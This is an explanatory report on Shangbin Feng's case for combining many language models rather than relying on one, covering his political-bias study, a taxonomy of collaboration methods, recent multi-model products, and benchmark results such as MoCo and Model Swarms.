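# Shangbin Feng's case for multi-LLM collaboration over single monolithic models

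## Feng's position and the argument that one model is not enough

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to write by predicting what comes next in large amounts of text. In the usual commercial arrangement, one organisation builds a general-purpose LLM that answers every request alone. Multi-LLM collaboration is a family of methods in which several different LLMs work together to produce an answer or a new model. Shangbin Feng, a natural language processing researcher at the University of Washington, argues that no single model represents the world's data, skills and people well enough, and that AI systems should consist of many models from many builders.

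An LLM processes text as tokens, which are chunks no longer than a word. It computes a score for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge collection of text and corrects the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a smaller, more specific collection, such as legal questions with good answers. The parameters stop changing when training ends, so the model has no information about later events unless someone trains it again or includes the news in its input.

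Feng comes from Yichang, China, and is a PhD student of Yulia Tsvetkov; his NVIDIA Research profile still listed him as a student in June 2026. According to the publication list on his website, his early papers dealt with detecting Twitter bots and political slant in the news. He now calls his subject "model collaboration". In a profile by the university's Allen School, he described the aim as a future in which "everyone everywhere could have a say in the future of AI". People would contribute training text, whole models or just comments in ordinary language, and these contributions would form a shared system.

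The main statement of the position is *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) posted it in February 2025, and a revised version (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) appeared in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's top conference. Its thirteen authors, including Tsvetkov, come from the University of Washington, New York University, Google, MIT and Stanford.

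### The 2023 study of political bias

Two years before the position paper, Feng had already tried combining models on a small scale, in a study of language models' political leanings. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) investigated whether models have such leanings, where they come from, and whether they affect tools built on the models. The study won a best paper award at ACL.

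The researchers began by giving 14 models, from BERT (2018) to GPT-4, the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places a respondent on a social axis and an economic axis, each running from −10 to 10. Models that write freely replied to each statement, and a separate classifier judged whether the reply agreed or disagreed. People checked 110 of the replies, and the classifier was right on 97% of those that took a clear stance. BERT and its relatives only fill in blanks, so the researchers had them complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and words like "oppose".

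The models fell in all four quadrants. BERT models were more socially conservative than GPT models, which the researchers tentatively attributed to older models having learned from books and newer ones from the web. The leanings were stronger on social questions (average magnitude 2.97) than on economic ones (0.87).

To find out whether training text causes the political leaning, they continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six collections of text, with left, centre and right collections from both news sites and Reddit, after filtering out hateful material. Left-leaning text generally moved a model left and right-leaning text moved it right. The most striking shift was RoBERTa's, from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis after training on left-leaning Reddit text. Most of the other shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text did not push a model to the extremes.

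The researchers then fine-tuned the left and right versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall scores differed little on hate speech and by up to 2.6 points on misinformation, but the models made different kinds of errors. On hate speech against Black people, the model trained on left-leaning Reddit data scored 89.84 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit data scored 88.03. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning model scored 85.13 and the right-leaning model 86.86. The right-leaning Reddit model was also the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men, which does not fit this pattern. On misinformation, left-leaning models were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with CNN and the New York Times, and right-leaning models did the opposite.

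Since the models erred in different places, Feng, Park and colleagues proposed a "partisan ensemble", which pools the judgments of models with different leanings. These are the balanced accuracy scores, in per cent:

| Task | RoBERTa with no partisan training | Best partisan model alone | Partisan ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, first dataset | 88.74 | 88.78 | 90.21 |
| Hate speech, second dataset | 90.26 | 90.19 | 91.84 |
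| Misinformation | 88.80 | 88.61 | 90.88 |

The ensemble beat every single model by 1.4 to 2.1 points. It is unclear whether political diversity produced the gain, because pooling several separately trained classifiers tends to help a little whatever their politics, and the comparison included no ensemble of models with similar political leanings. The researchers also warned that an ensemble costs more to run and may need people to settle disagreements. They suggested an alternative that uses only one model. Because models were better at catching falsehoods from the side opposite their own leaning, a developer could choose the training text to suit the job.

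The study's broader conclusion was that no language model can be entirely free of social bias. If that is right, developers cannot build a single neutral model, and must choose between one model with a slant and several models with different slants.

### What a single model leaves out

The position paper extends this point far beyond politics. Its central concept is underrepresentation, meaning the data, skills or people that a single model covers poorly.

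The first problem with a single model is its training data, which is a snapshot of the text available at the time and goes out of date. Some text, such as private records and copyrighted work, should be left out of the data, though a user may need it for a personal or specialised request. Majority languages far outweigh dialects and small languages in the data, and unspoken social norms hardly appear because people seldom write them down. A pool of models (the set available to a collaborative system) also goes out of date, since each member has its own training date, but replacing one small specialist is cheaper than retraining a very large model. A hospital, for example, could train a local model on its own records and use it with a larger model elsewhere. Feng and colleagues admit that outsiders might still extract private text from such a local model, and leave the safeguards to future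 work.

The authors claim that no LLM is "Pareto-optimal" in its skills, by which they mean that none is at least as good as every rival on all tasks. They support this with three leaderboards, each led by a different model. Google's Gemini ranked first on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o led HELM, which leans towards question answering and mathematics. A fine-tuned version of InternLM, an openly available model, led Big-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The authors add that these leaders would do worse than multilingual models on tests of dialects and less common languages, but they give no scores to support this.

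Feng has since tied the skills claim to an analogy with people. In the abstract of *Protocols of Model Collaboration*, a February 2026 talk at Stanford, Feng wrote that there is no "general-purpose" human and that specialised individuals achieve together what they cannot alone. But people specialise largely because life is short and they can't copy one another's training, which weakens the analogy. A developer can train one network on the texts of every profession, so other factors must limit a model's breadth, such as the cost of training or interference between skills.

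The claim about people concerns both the models' values and who builds them. LLMs often take on a Western cultural outlook, and training tends to reinforce whatever view is most common in the text. Feng and his coauthors cite the 2023 study, among others, as evidence. They make a good point that these models were already trained on an enormously varied web and are still lopsided, so adding more of it is unlikely to fix the problem. Relying on one model also means relying on one team, and they describe the leading teams as increasingly alike, with members who work at large technology companies, hold advanced degrees, and come disproportionately from some demographic groups. Their source, a US government report on the high-tech workforce from 2014 to 2022, is a reasonable proxy, but it covers an entire industry, and mostly the years before ChatGPT.

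### Patching one model, or sharing one

An obvious reply is to fix the single model. Feng and colleagues call this a "band-aid approach" and go through the options.

A developer can address missing data by collecting more text and retraining the model, but this is expensive to do often and doesn't help with text that should stay private. Another option is retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Feng and his coauthors object that a model may not make full use of what it receives. This is their weakest reply. One of the two works they cite for it, by Sprague and colleagues, is about asking models to reason step by step and has little to do with retrieval. More seriously, the objection applies to their own proposal. When LLMs collaborate by exchanging text, one model's output becomes part of another's input, and the receiving model may not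 make full use of that either.

A developer can address missing skills by fine-tuning the model on examples of the weak task. But the model uses the same parameters for every task, so changing them for one can damage others. In bad cases the model loses an ability it had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This objection has a clear mechanism and favours separate models, at least as long as they stay separate, since interference can return once someone merges their parameters.

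To account for people its model leaves out, a company can survey different communities and act on the answers. Feng and colleagues do not criticize this method, but they argue that companies have little reason to take large steps in this direction without an obvious profit. That may well be true, but it is a claim about business, and it leaves open who would pay to build and maintain a collaborative system for the same unprofitable users. They concede elsewhere in the paper that industry has made limited use of multi-LLM methods.

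An appendix to the 2026 version addresses two opposing views. The first is the patching view. The authors repeat the objections above but concede that it is "not impossible" that future progress will produce a single LLM with perfect representation. They argue that collaboration is the more concrete and efficient plan because it reuses models that already exist. The body of the paper makes a similar concession about future algorithms and architectures. The title is therefore more absolute than the paper's claim. The authors are recommending where researchers should put their effort, given how models behave now, and have not proved that one model cannot be enough.

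The other opposing view is that people could collaborate inside a single model. Different communities could contribute training text, engineering teams could each train part of the network, and users could supply the preferences that shape its behaviour. Feng and colleagues accept that this is possible but argue that whole models are the more natural unit of collaboration. Open-source developers already share models by default, while the companies rich enough to run a shared training effort have competitive reasons to keep their development closed. Feng and colleagues also count 2,134,229 LLMs openly available on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, as of October 2025. That number looks like the site's total for models of every kind, including image and speech models, so the true supply of LLMs is smaller, though still very large. If the strongest models stay closed, that also limits multi-LLM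 collaboration, because a system can send them requests and read their answers but cannot access their parameters.

The idea of composing AI from parts predates this paper. In 2021 Colin Raffel, a machine learning researcher, called on the field to build models the way programmers build open-source software. Feng and colleagues take up that vision and identify an obstacle. Programmers can change one component of a program without disturbing the others, but no one yet knows how to contain a model's expertise that neatly. In 2024 Yilun Du and Leslie Pack Kaelbling argued, under the subtitle "A single model is not all you need", for combining several generative models in computer vision, robotics and reinforcement learning, but they discussed language only briefly. Feng's group adds a detailed case for language models and an emphasis on people alongside performance.

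### Whether one model leads everywhere in late 2026

The leaderboard evidence for the skills claim dates from 24 November 2024. Feng and colleagues used it in the preprint, and the July 2026 version still has the same three leaders, the same date and the word "currently". As of December 2026, every model in that evidence is long out of date.

The pattern has survived, in a narrower form. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, merges many benchmarks into one scale, and Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke the scale down by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led overall, with 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering Fable 5.1 was ahead, 167 to 164. Both companies have since released successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which hold the top two places on Epoch's overall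 scale according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

On a harder test, too, no single model was best in every field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ran the newest models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. Kan and colleagues describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering, and they found that Gemini 4 Neon, sixth overall with 10.1%, was the best at biology. They suspect this is because the OpenAI and Anthropic models refuse more biology tasks on safety grounds. If so, some of the differences in which model leads each field come from company policy and have little to do with skill.

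Different models also lead on different measures of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that publishes *All evaluations*, has a benchmark that separately measures how much a model knows and how often it answers wrongly when it should have declined, which the firm calls the hallucination rate. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best combined score, 44 to Fable 5.1's 43, while Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It declines nearly every question it cannot answer correctly, which is a virtue but does not make it a useful source of facts.

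No model is yet best at everything, but different developers share the lead now than in 2024. An openly available model, fine-tuned by outsiders, topped one of the three leaderboards in the position paper. On GDPx, Kan and colleagues put Google's models decisively behind both OpenAI's and Anthropic's in virtually all fields. Someone with two subscriptions could have the best model for most technical or professional tasks, which is far from needing a pool of models built by thousands of independent parties. This may not hold for dialects and small languages, because rankings in mathematics, code and professional work are weak evidence of how well models handle them.

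Cost and speed would be reasons to use more than one model even if a single model ranked first on every benchmark. O'Shei (2026) noted in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's general index but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. He recommends calling such models only when cheaper, faster ones fail.

None of this shows that combining models would supply what a single model lacks. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 75, with 65 in common. B is then right on 10 of the 20 questions that A gets wrong, so a perfect chooser would score 90. But a real chooser has to pick between the models without knowing the answer, and on 25 questions only one of them is right. Choosing at random would score 77.5 on average, which is worse than using A alone. To beat A, the chooser has to be right on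 more than 60% of those 25 questions. If A also got all of B's 75 correct questions right, no chooser could improve on A.

Average scores cannot show which of these cases holds. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch's everyday work, and the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Whether the two would do better together depends on how much their errors overlap. Models that exchange text might also reach answers that neither finds alone, or lead each other to abandon correct ones, and only experiments on the combined system can show which happens.

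Questions about values often have no correct answer for a chooser to find, so somebody has to decide which community's model counts on which question. In the 2023 study, most of the partisan training moved a model only a little from where it started, which supports Feng's view that a developer cannot easily retrain a slant out of a single model. But the result also suggests a further difficulty for collaboration, because if many communities fine-tune the same popular base model, as people with little money are likely to do, their models may keep much of its outlook.

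## Four levels at which language models can work together

Feng and colleagues sort the ways of combining LLMs into four levels (API, text, logit and weight) by how much access a method needs to each model and what the models exchange. An API, or application programming interface, is the connection through which one program sends requests to another. Logits are a model's raw scores for every possible next token, and weights are its parameters. Someone who can only send a model requests can do less with it than someone who can see its logits, who in turn can do less than someone with a copy of its weights. Researchers had developed most of the methods separately, and Feng and colleagues aim to present them as one family.

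### API level: choosing who answers

At the API level, the system decides which model in the pool should answer. In routing, it decides before any of them has written anything. The router is often a small model trained on past requests, each labeled with the LLM that gave the better answer. A simpler router finds the past requests most similar to the new one and picks the LLM that did best on those. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a software library with 26 collaboration methods, also includes a version with no training, in which an LLM reads a short description of each model and picks one.

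In cascading, a small model answers first, and the system passes the request to a larger one if the answer looks doubtful. FrugalGPT, a 2023 system by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, uses a separate scoring model to predict the quality of each answer and passes the request on when the score falls below a threshold. Other cascades check whether the small model gives the same answer when asked several times, or how much probability it assigned to the tokens it wrote.

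Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per request, the large one costs 20, and a cascade defers 30% of requests to the large model. The small model runs on every request and the large one on 30% of them, so the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units, against 20 for always using the large model. A router that sent the same 30% straight to the large model would cost 6.7 units plus its own running cost. The cascade can base its decision on the small model's answer, while the router has to decide from the question alone. But users with hard questions wait for both models, and if the small model is confident in a wrong answer, the user receives that answer.

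### Text level: reading each other's output

At the text level, models exchange written output. They can split a problem into parts, or specialist models can write background notes for the model that answers. They can also give each other feedback. In debate, each model answers independently, then reads the others' answers and revises its own. After some rounds, one model summarises the result.

The compute needed for a debate grows quickly. With three models and two rounds (the independent answers and one revision), a debate takes seven generations (six answers and a summary), while a single model would need one. If each model also writes a separate comment on each of the other two answers before revising, the total rises to 13. The inputs grow too, because every model has to process what the others wrote.

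According to Feng and colleagues, much of the research is at this level, probably because this kind of collaboration works with closed commercial models, is easy to build, and leaves intermediate text that a person can inspect. They also warn about cost, methods that fail to carry over from one task to another, and errors that spread between models. For example, if the first model misreads a date in a contract and passes on only a summary, the second model can't detect the error.

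### Logit level: combining scores for the next token

Logit-level methods combine the models' predictions before the system picks each token. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and two models disagree about them:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.325 |
| Product, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

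Averaging leaves the middle token barely ahead. Multiplying gives 0.03, 0.1225 and 0.03. Dividing each by their sum, 0.1825, gives the middle token a probability of about 0.67. Adding the models' logits has the same effect as multiplying their probabilities, because logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant.

Multiplying the models' probabilities favours tokens that are plausible under every model, so a very low probability from any one model can nearly rule a token out. This is a problem for Feng's purpose. Suppose a dialect model gives the right word a probability of 0.90 and a wrong word 0.05, while a general model gives them 0.001 and 0.90. The wrong word wins by 0.045 to 0.0009. The system can give the dialect model more influence, but it then needs a way to determine when to do so.

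Some methods subtract a model's predictions as well as adding them. The model whose scores the system adds is the expert, and the one whose scores it subtracts is the anti-expert:

combined score = base score + α × (expert score − anti-expert score)

α sets the strength of the correction. If the anti-expert is a model fine-tuned to write toxic text, subtracting its scores makes toxic words less likely. The same arithmetic can transfer the effect of fine-tuning from a small model to a much larger one, without changing the larger model's parameters, by adding the change in the small model's scores to the larger model's scores.

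MoCo's version ranks the *n* models in the pool by their scores on practice questions and then computes p₁ + α(p₁ + … + pₖ − pₙ₋ₖ₊₁ − … − pₙ) for each token. Here pᵢ is the *i*-th best model's probability for the token, and *k* is the number of models taken from each end of the ranking. If A is the better of the two models in the table, with *k* = 1 and α = 0.5, the three tokens get 0.875, 0.35 and −0.225. The last number cannot be a probability, so the system has to rule that token out.

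This method requires the models to share a vocabulary, the numbered list of tokens a model can produce. Token 1,000 might be "tree" in one model and "ing" in another, and one model may split a word that another treats as a single token, so adding scores position by position would combine scores for unrelated pieces of text. The method also requires each model's full list of scores, which companies that sell access to closed models seldom provide.

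### Weight level: merging models and searching between them

The simplest weight-level method is to average each parameter across the models. If a parameter is 0.2 in one model, 0.5 in another and 0.8 in a third, it becomes 0.5 in the merged model. A plain average can include a bad model, so a method called greedy soup starts with the best model and tries adding the others to the average one at a time, keeping each only if the score on practice questions improves.

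Another approach keeps the specialised parts separate. Developers train small modules on different subjects and insert them side by side into one network. They then train the modules to work together, so that the network uses different ones for different tokens, sentences or tasks.

Feng's own method, *Model Swarms* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), treats merging as a search. It adapts particle swarm optimisation, a 1995 technique in which many candidate solutions move through a space of possibilities and are drawn towards the best places any of them has found. A model's location, *x*, is its full list of parameter values, and its velocity, *v*, is the direction it is moving in. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-7B, an open Google model, on ten kinds of data to get ten specialists. They then added ten blends of random pairs of these and scored all 20 models on about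 200 practice examples.

At each step, every model updates its velocity and then its location:

v ← [a·v + b(p − x) + c(g − x) − d(w − x)] / (a + b + c + d)

x ← x + λv

The first term keeps some of the model's current direction. The second pulls the model towards *p*, the best location it has visited, and the third towards *g*, the best location any model has visited. The last pushes it away from *w*, the worst location so far. Each of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* is a fixed strength multiplied by a fresh random number between 0 and 1, which stops the models from all taking the same path. The step size λ shrinks by 5% each round. A model that has not improved for several rounds returns to its personal best with zero velocity. The search ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if *g* stops changing, and the output is the single model at *g*. Only 10.4% of the final winners started in first place, which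 is a reason to move the whole pool and not just the initial best model.

The subtraction p − x only makes sense if each parameter has a counterpart in the other model, so the models need the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and sizes of layers. Even that may not be enough, because two networks trained separately from scratch can store similar skills in different places, and averaging their parameters can ruin those skills. Model Swarms used fine-tuned copies of one base model, which avoid this problem.

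There are ways around the restriction. Feng and colleagues also tried "token swarms", in which the search adjusts how much each model's next-token probabilities count towards the combined prediction. This let them combine four Gemma models with four from the Mistral family, but it leaves each model's abilities unchanged. In a test with 16 assorted models, the MoCo researchers trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model, each to imitate one of the others, and then merged the copies, though a copy may lose some of what made the model it imitates worth including.

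### Stages of development and the cost of an answer

The position paper also classifies collaboration by the stage of a model's life at which it happens. In pretraining, developers can divide the training text by subject and train a separate specialist on each part. In post-training, which includes fine-tuning, several models can produce the training material. In one MoCo method, two models compete to answer a request, the rest judge them, and all the models then train on the verdicts. Most collaboration happens at inference, while a user is waiting for an answer.

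Feng and colleagues rank the levels by inference cost, from most to least expensive, as text, logit, API and weight. The compute formulas in MoCo allow a rough check. For three models of equal size, counting one model's answer as 1:

| Level | What the models must share | Method | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A language | Debate, two rounds | 6, plus the summary |
| Text | A language | Majority vote | 3 |
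| Logit | Vocabulary | Averaged probabilities | 3 |
| API | Nothing | Cascade, half deferred at each step | 1.75 |
| API | Nothing | Routing | 1, plus the router |
| Weight | Usually architecture | Any merged model | 1 |

The ranking holds as a rule of thumb, though a majority vote uses no more compute than logit averaging. The ranking fails when the models differ in size. The cascade in the earlier example used an average of 7 units per request because most requests never reached the large model, whereas a merged model as big as the large one would use 20 every time.

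The ranking also leaves out the work done in advance. A full-length Model Swarms search has 20 models answer 200 questions in each of 50 rounds, or 200,000 answers in total, and the researchers repeated the search to find good settings. This work is worthwhile for a model that will serve millions of requests, but probably not for a small community's chatbot.

### Where the scheme fits badly

The taxonomy is most useful for showing what a builder can attempt with a given set of models. Closed models mostly limit a builder to the API and text levels, while downloadable models allow all four if their vocabularies and architectures match.

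The four levels are less reliable for classifying individual methods, and Feng's group has placed one method, Co-LLM, under three of them. Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024) introduced Co-LLM in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*. In Co-LLM, a base model writes an answer and hands over individual tokens to an assistant model. *Token Level Routing Inference System for Edge Devices* (2025) explains that the base model defers whenever its estimated probability of needing help with the next token exceeds a threshold. The position paper, which Shen and Lang co-authored, cites Co-LLM under the text level and again under the logit level, as an extreme case in which one model gets all the influence over a token. MoCo lists it under the API level.

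Switch Generation is another awkward case. In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) started from the observation that training a model to follow instructions and reason well can make it less creative and worse at judging its own uncertainty. They used three successive versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, from raw to fully trained. A small "switcher" model reads the question and the answer so far, then picks which version writes the next 50 tokens. A 512-token answer therefore has up to 11 segments, and the fully trained version always writes the first and last.

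To train the switcher, the researchers took a partly written answer, had each version add a segment, and finished each result 32 times with randomly chosen versions. They labeled the version whose segment led to the highest average score as the correct choice at that point. With three versions and 10,000 points per task, this required 960,000 completions per task.

MoCo's taxonomy sorts methods by both the access they need and the information the models exchange, and these criteria can place the same method at different levels. MoCo lists Switch Generation under the API level because the method selects among models, but each version continues text that the others wrote, which is text-level exchange. MoCo also lists Nudging under the API level. Nudging brings in a second model when the first gives its next token too low a probability, so it needs scores that a basic API may not return.

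Yadav, Raffel and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Model MoErging*, avoid this by recording several design choices separately. Their survey covers only systems that reuse specialised models from independent contributors and choose among them adaptively. For each method they note, among other things, whether it routes once per task, per request or per step, whether it uses a few specialists or all of them, and whether it mixes their outputs or their parameters. Co-LLM would be easy to classify, since it routes at every step and uses one model at a time. Debate does not fit naturally into their scheme, and Feng and colleagues can fairly claim broader coverage.

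Yadav and colleagues also ask whether contributors must share their training data. Feng's levels don't cover this, but it could matter more than anything else about the method to the hospital that trains a model on its own records. Two weight-level methods may need the same access to the hospital's model, while only one may need the patient records to train its router.

### Commercial products in 2025 and 2026

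Feng and colleagues suggest that industry has made limited use of multi-LLM methods partly because many need extra trained parts, such as routers, which open-source developers seldom share. They want future methods to work with the models as they are.

The claim that API-level collaboration has limited use was already out of date when the paper appeared in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as users switching models by hand, and a company with that much user data has little trouble training a router. However, both models were OpenAI's own, and the company planned to merge them into a single model "in the near future", so it evidently saw routing as temporary. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had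 thought GPT-5 was a single model and that many critics blamed the router for GPT-5's disappointing launch.

Products that combine models from different developers at the text level appeared in 2026. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council in February. Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity* says that three leading models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, answer the same question, and another model merges the answers and points out where they conflict. Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) reports that Perplexity's stated reason was that any single model has blind spots, which is close to Feng's argument.

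In March Microsoft added two similar features to Researcher, the report-writing tool in its Copilot assistant. In Critique, OpenAI's GPT drafts a report and Anthropic's Claude revises it. In Microsoft's own Model Council, both models write full reports, which come with a summary comparing them. On Microsoft's blog, gauravanand (2026) reported in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* that Critique scored 7.0 points higher on a research benchmark than the best system in the benchmark's original paper. That system was a rival company's product, so the gap doesn't show how much the second model contributed. Critique was available only to customers in an early-access programme, and Microsoft (2026) still listed it as in development on 4 August.

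Businesses also combine models. International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026) reported a study by F5, a company that sells software for managing network traffic, in which organisations used seven AI models on average and 52% chained or coordinated several. The average of seven is weak evidence of collaboration, since a firm may use different models for unrelated jobs, and F5 has a commercial interest in complicated set-ups. The 52% is more relevant, if respondents used "chaining" to mean roughly what Feng means by collaboration.

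It is harder for outsiders to tell whether companies use logit- and weight-level methods, because they can merge their own models before release without telling anyone. Rival companies are unlikely to combine their models in these ways while the leading models stay closed. The products that do combine models from different developers rely on a handful of large companies, whose dominance Feng objects to, and give independent communities no way to contribute their own models.

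## Benchmark experiments comparing several models with one

Suppose three models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a system takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of the questions and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the vote scores 78.4%. If the models all fail on the same questions, the vote scores 70%. If exactly two models are wrong whenever any model is wrong, the vote fails on 45% of the questions and scores 55%, which is worse than each model alone.

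The accuracy of a majority vote depends on the models' individual accuracies as well as the independence of their errors. If three models have independent errors and accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, their majority vote scores 86.8%, which is worse than the strongest model alone. Researchers therefore usually compare a collaborative system with the best single model in its pool. A strict test would also give that model as much computing and training as the whole system gets, but few experiments do.

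### The abstention study and MoCo

In early work on reliability, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether LLMs could help each other recognise when to decline a question. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* compares their new methods with 11 existing ones, using Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT on four datasets. In the "cooperate" method, reviewers comment on a proposed answer and a judge model accepts or rejects it. In "compete", other models argue for different answers, and the system declines if the first model changes its answer in most cases. One of the new methods had the highest accuracy on the questions it answered in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Decisions about whether to answer or decline improved by up to 19.3%.

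Compete got some of its accuracy by declining many questions. With ChatGPT on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 94.7% of the answers it let through were correct, compared with 84.0% for the best older method. But only 60.2% of its decisions to answer or decline were right, compared with 74.3% for one older method.

Cooperate had two versions, one with different LLMs as reviewers and one with a single model acting as several experts. For Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, using different LLMs led to better decisions on three of the four datasets. For ChatGPT, the strongest of the three models, the single-model version did better on three of the four. A likely reason is that weak models benefit more from stronger reviewers than a strong model does from weaker ones.

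The MoCo library, released in January 2026 and later revised, allowed a much broader comparison. Feng and colleagues ran most of its methods on two pools of three models. One pool held specialists that they had fine-tuned on different data, and the other held general models from three developers (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B). Collaboration beat the best single model in 61.0% of the settings, but the methods varied enormously. These are some of the average scores:

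| Method | Level | Specialised pool | General pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | None | 0.549 | 0.582 |
| Model Swarms | Weight | 0.729 | Not possible |
| Sparta Alignment (models compete, judge and train) | Text | 0.707 | 0.658 |
| LLM Blender (ranks answers and fuses the best) | Text | 0.550 | 0.694 |
| Prompt routing | API | 0.558 | 0.649 |
| Trained router | API | 0.552 | 0.539 |
| Multi-agent refinement | Text | 0.473 | 0.541 |
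| Logit fusion | Logit | 0.450 | Not possible |

A method picked at random would have done no better than the best single model about 40% of the time. Plain majority voting raised the specialised pool's score on question answering from 0.588 to 0.622 but lowered it on mathematics from 0.774 to 0.608.

About half of Model Swarms' lead comes from instruction following, which was graded by a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The Model Swarms search was probably optimising for that same reward model. On the other five subjects, Model Swarms still had a large lead, averaging 0.693 against 0.584 for the best single model.

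### Scaling up to 32 models

Feng, Wang and colleagues reported a larger test in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (June 2026). They collected 61 models from academic labs and kept the 32 that scored best on held-out questions. These models averaged 5.32 billion parameters. They combined 2 to 32 of the models with 14 methods and tested the combined systems on 15 tasks. The best systems beat the strongest baselines by 15.42% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.09% to 21.13%. They beat Llama 3.1 405B, which has 2.38 times as many parameters as all 32 models together, by 17.15%.

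The gains differ greatly by subject:

| Subject | Strongest baseline | Best collaborative system | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question answering | 0.785 | 0.813 | 3.5% |
| Reasoning | 0.757 | 0.797 | 5.2% |
| Knowledge | 0.348 | 0.370 | 6.3% |
| Safety | 0.566 | 0.690 | 21.9% |
| Instruction following | 8.36 | 12.22 | 46.2% |

These gains average 16.6%, slightly more than the published figure, and instruction following accounts for over half of the total. The percentage gain for instruction following means little because reward-model scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to both scores would leave the ranking unchanged but cut the gain from 46% to 21%. On the four subjects scored from 0 to 1, the average gain is 9.2%, or 5.0% without safety. These gains are respectable for such small models, but much smaller than the published figure.

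Model Swarms does seem to follow instructions better than Llama 3.1 405B. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Model Swarms won or tied almost every time. It also scored higher on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer followed the instructions.

Routing often stopped improving or got worse as the pool grew, because more candidates make it harder to find the right one. The researchers tried a cascade as a remedy, but its mathematics score fell from 0.537 with two models to 0.382 with 32. Routing was most useful when the pool contained an obvious specialist, such as a coding model for coding tasks. The three methods with the best average rank (Model Swarms, Sparta Alignment and multi-agent fine-tuning) all change the models' parameters, so they can't be used with closed commercial models.

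Model Swarms, which came first, produces one merged model that answers alone. That model uses about 76 times less computing per query than Llama 3.1 405B. The result supports building AI from many people's work, but it is weaker evidence that a single model cannot be enough.

### Diversity, emergence and compositional strength

Feng and colleagues separated the effect of diversity from that of pool size by keeping the pool at eight models and varying which models it contained. They averaged the results over four methods. Replacing eight copies of the top-ranked model with eight different models raised performance by 14.5%. Using models from eight institutions instead of one raised it by 18.0%, and replacing most of the American models with foreign ones raised it by 18.8%. In the fourth comparison, pools whose members gave more varied answers did 3.8% better than pools whose members agreed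 more. The four gains average 13.8%.

Diversity had the smallest effect when measured most directly, but the pools in that comparison were fairly similar, with average disagreement rising only from 51% to 59%. Changing institutions and countries also changed which models were in the pool, so some of those gains may come from better models rather than diversity. The test with eight copies isolates diversity better, but it puts Model Swarms at a disadvantage. Identical copies start at the same point, so the differences that guide its search are all zero.

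Feng uses "collaborative emergence" to describe a system solving problems that every model in its pool fails alone. In the MoCo experiments, systems solved 18.5% of such problems on average, but Feng and colleagues had not checked how many a single model would solve with more attempts. They added that baseline in the larger study, where collaborative systems solved over 15% of the problems that all 32 models had failed. The strongest model, sampled 32 times, solved only 0.84% to 3.69% of them, depending on the dataset. A tougher baseline would resample every model in the pool and include a single model trained on the same practice questions, since training can teach a model to solve problems it used to fail.

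Feng and colleagues also propose measuring how useful a model is to a group. They define the compositional strength of a model *m* in a pool *M* as

compositional strength of *m* = average over methods of (score of *M* − score of *M* without *m*)

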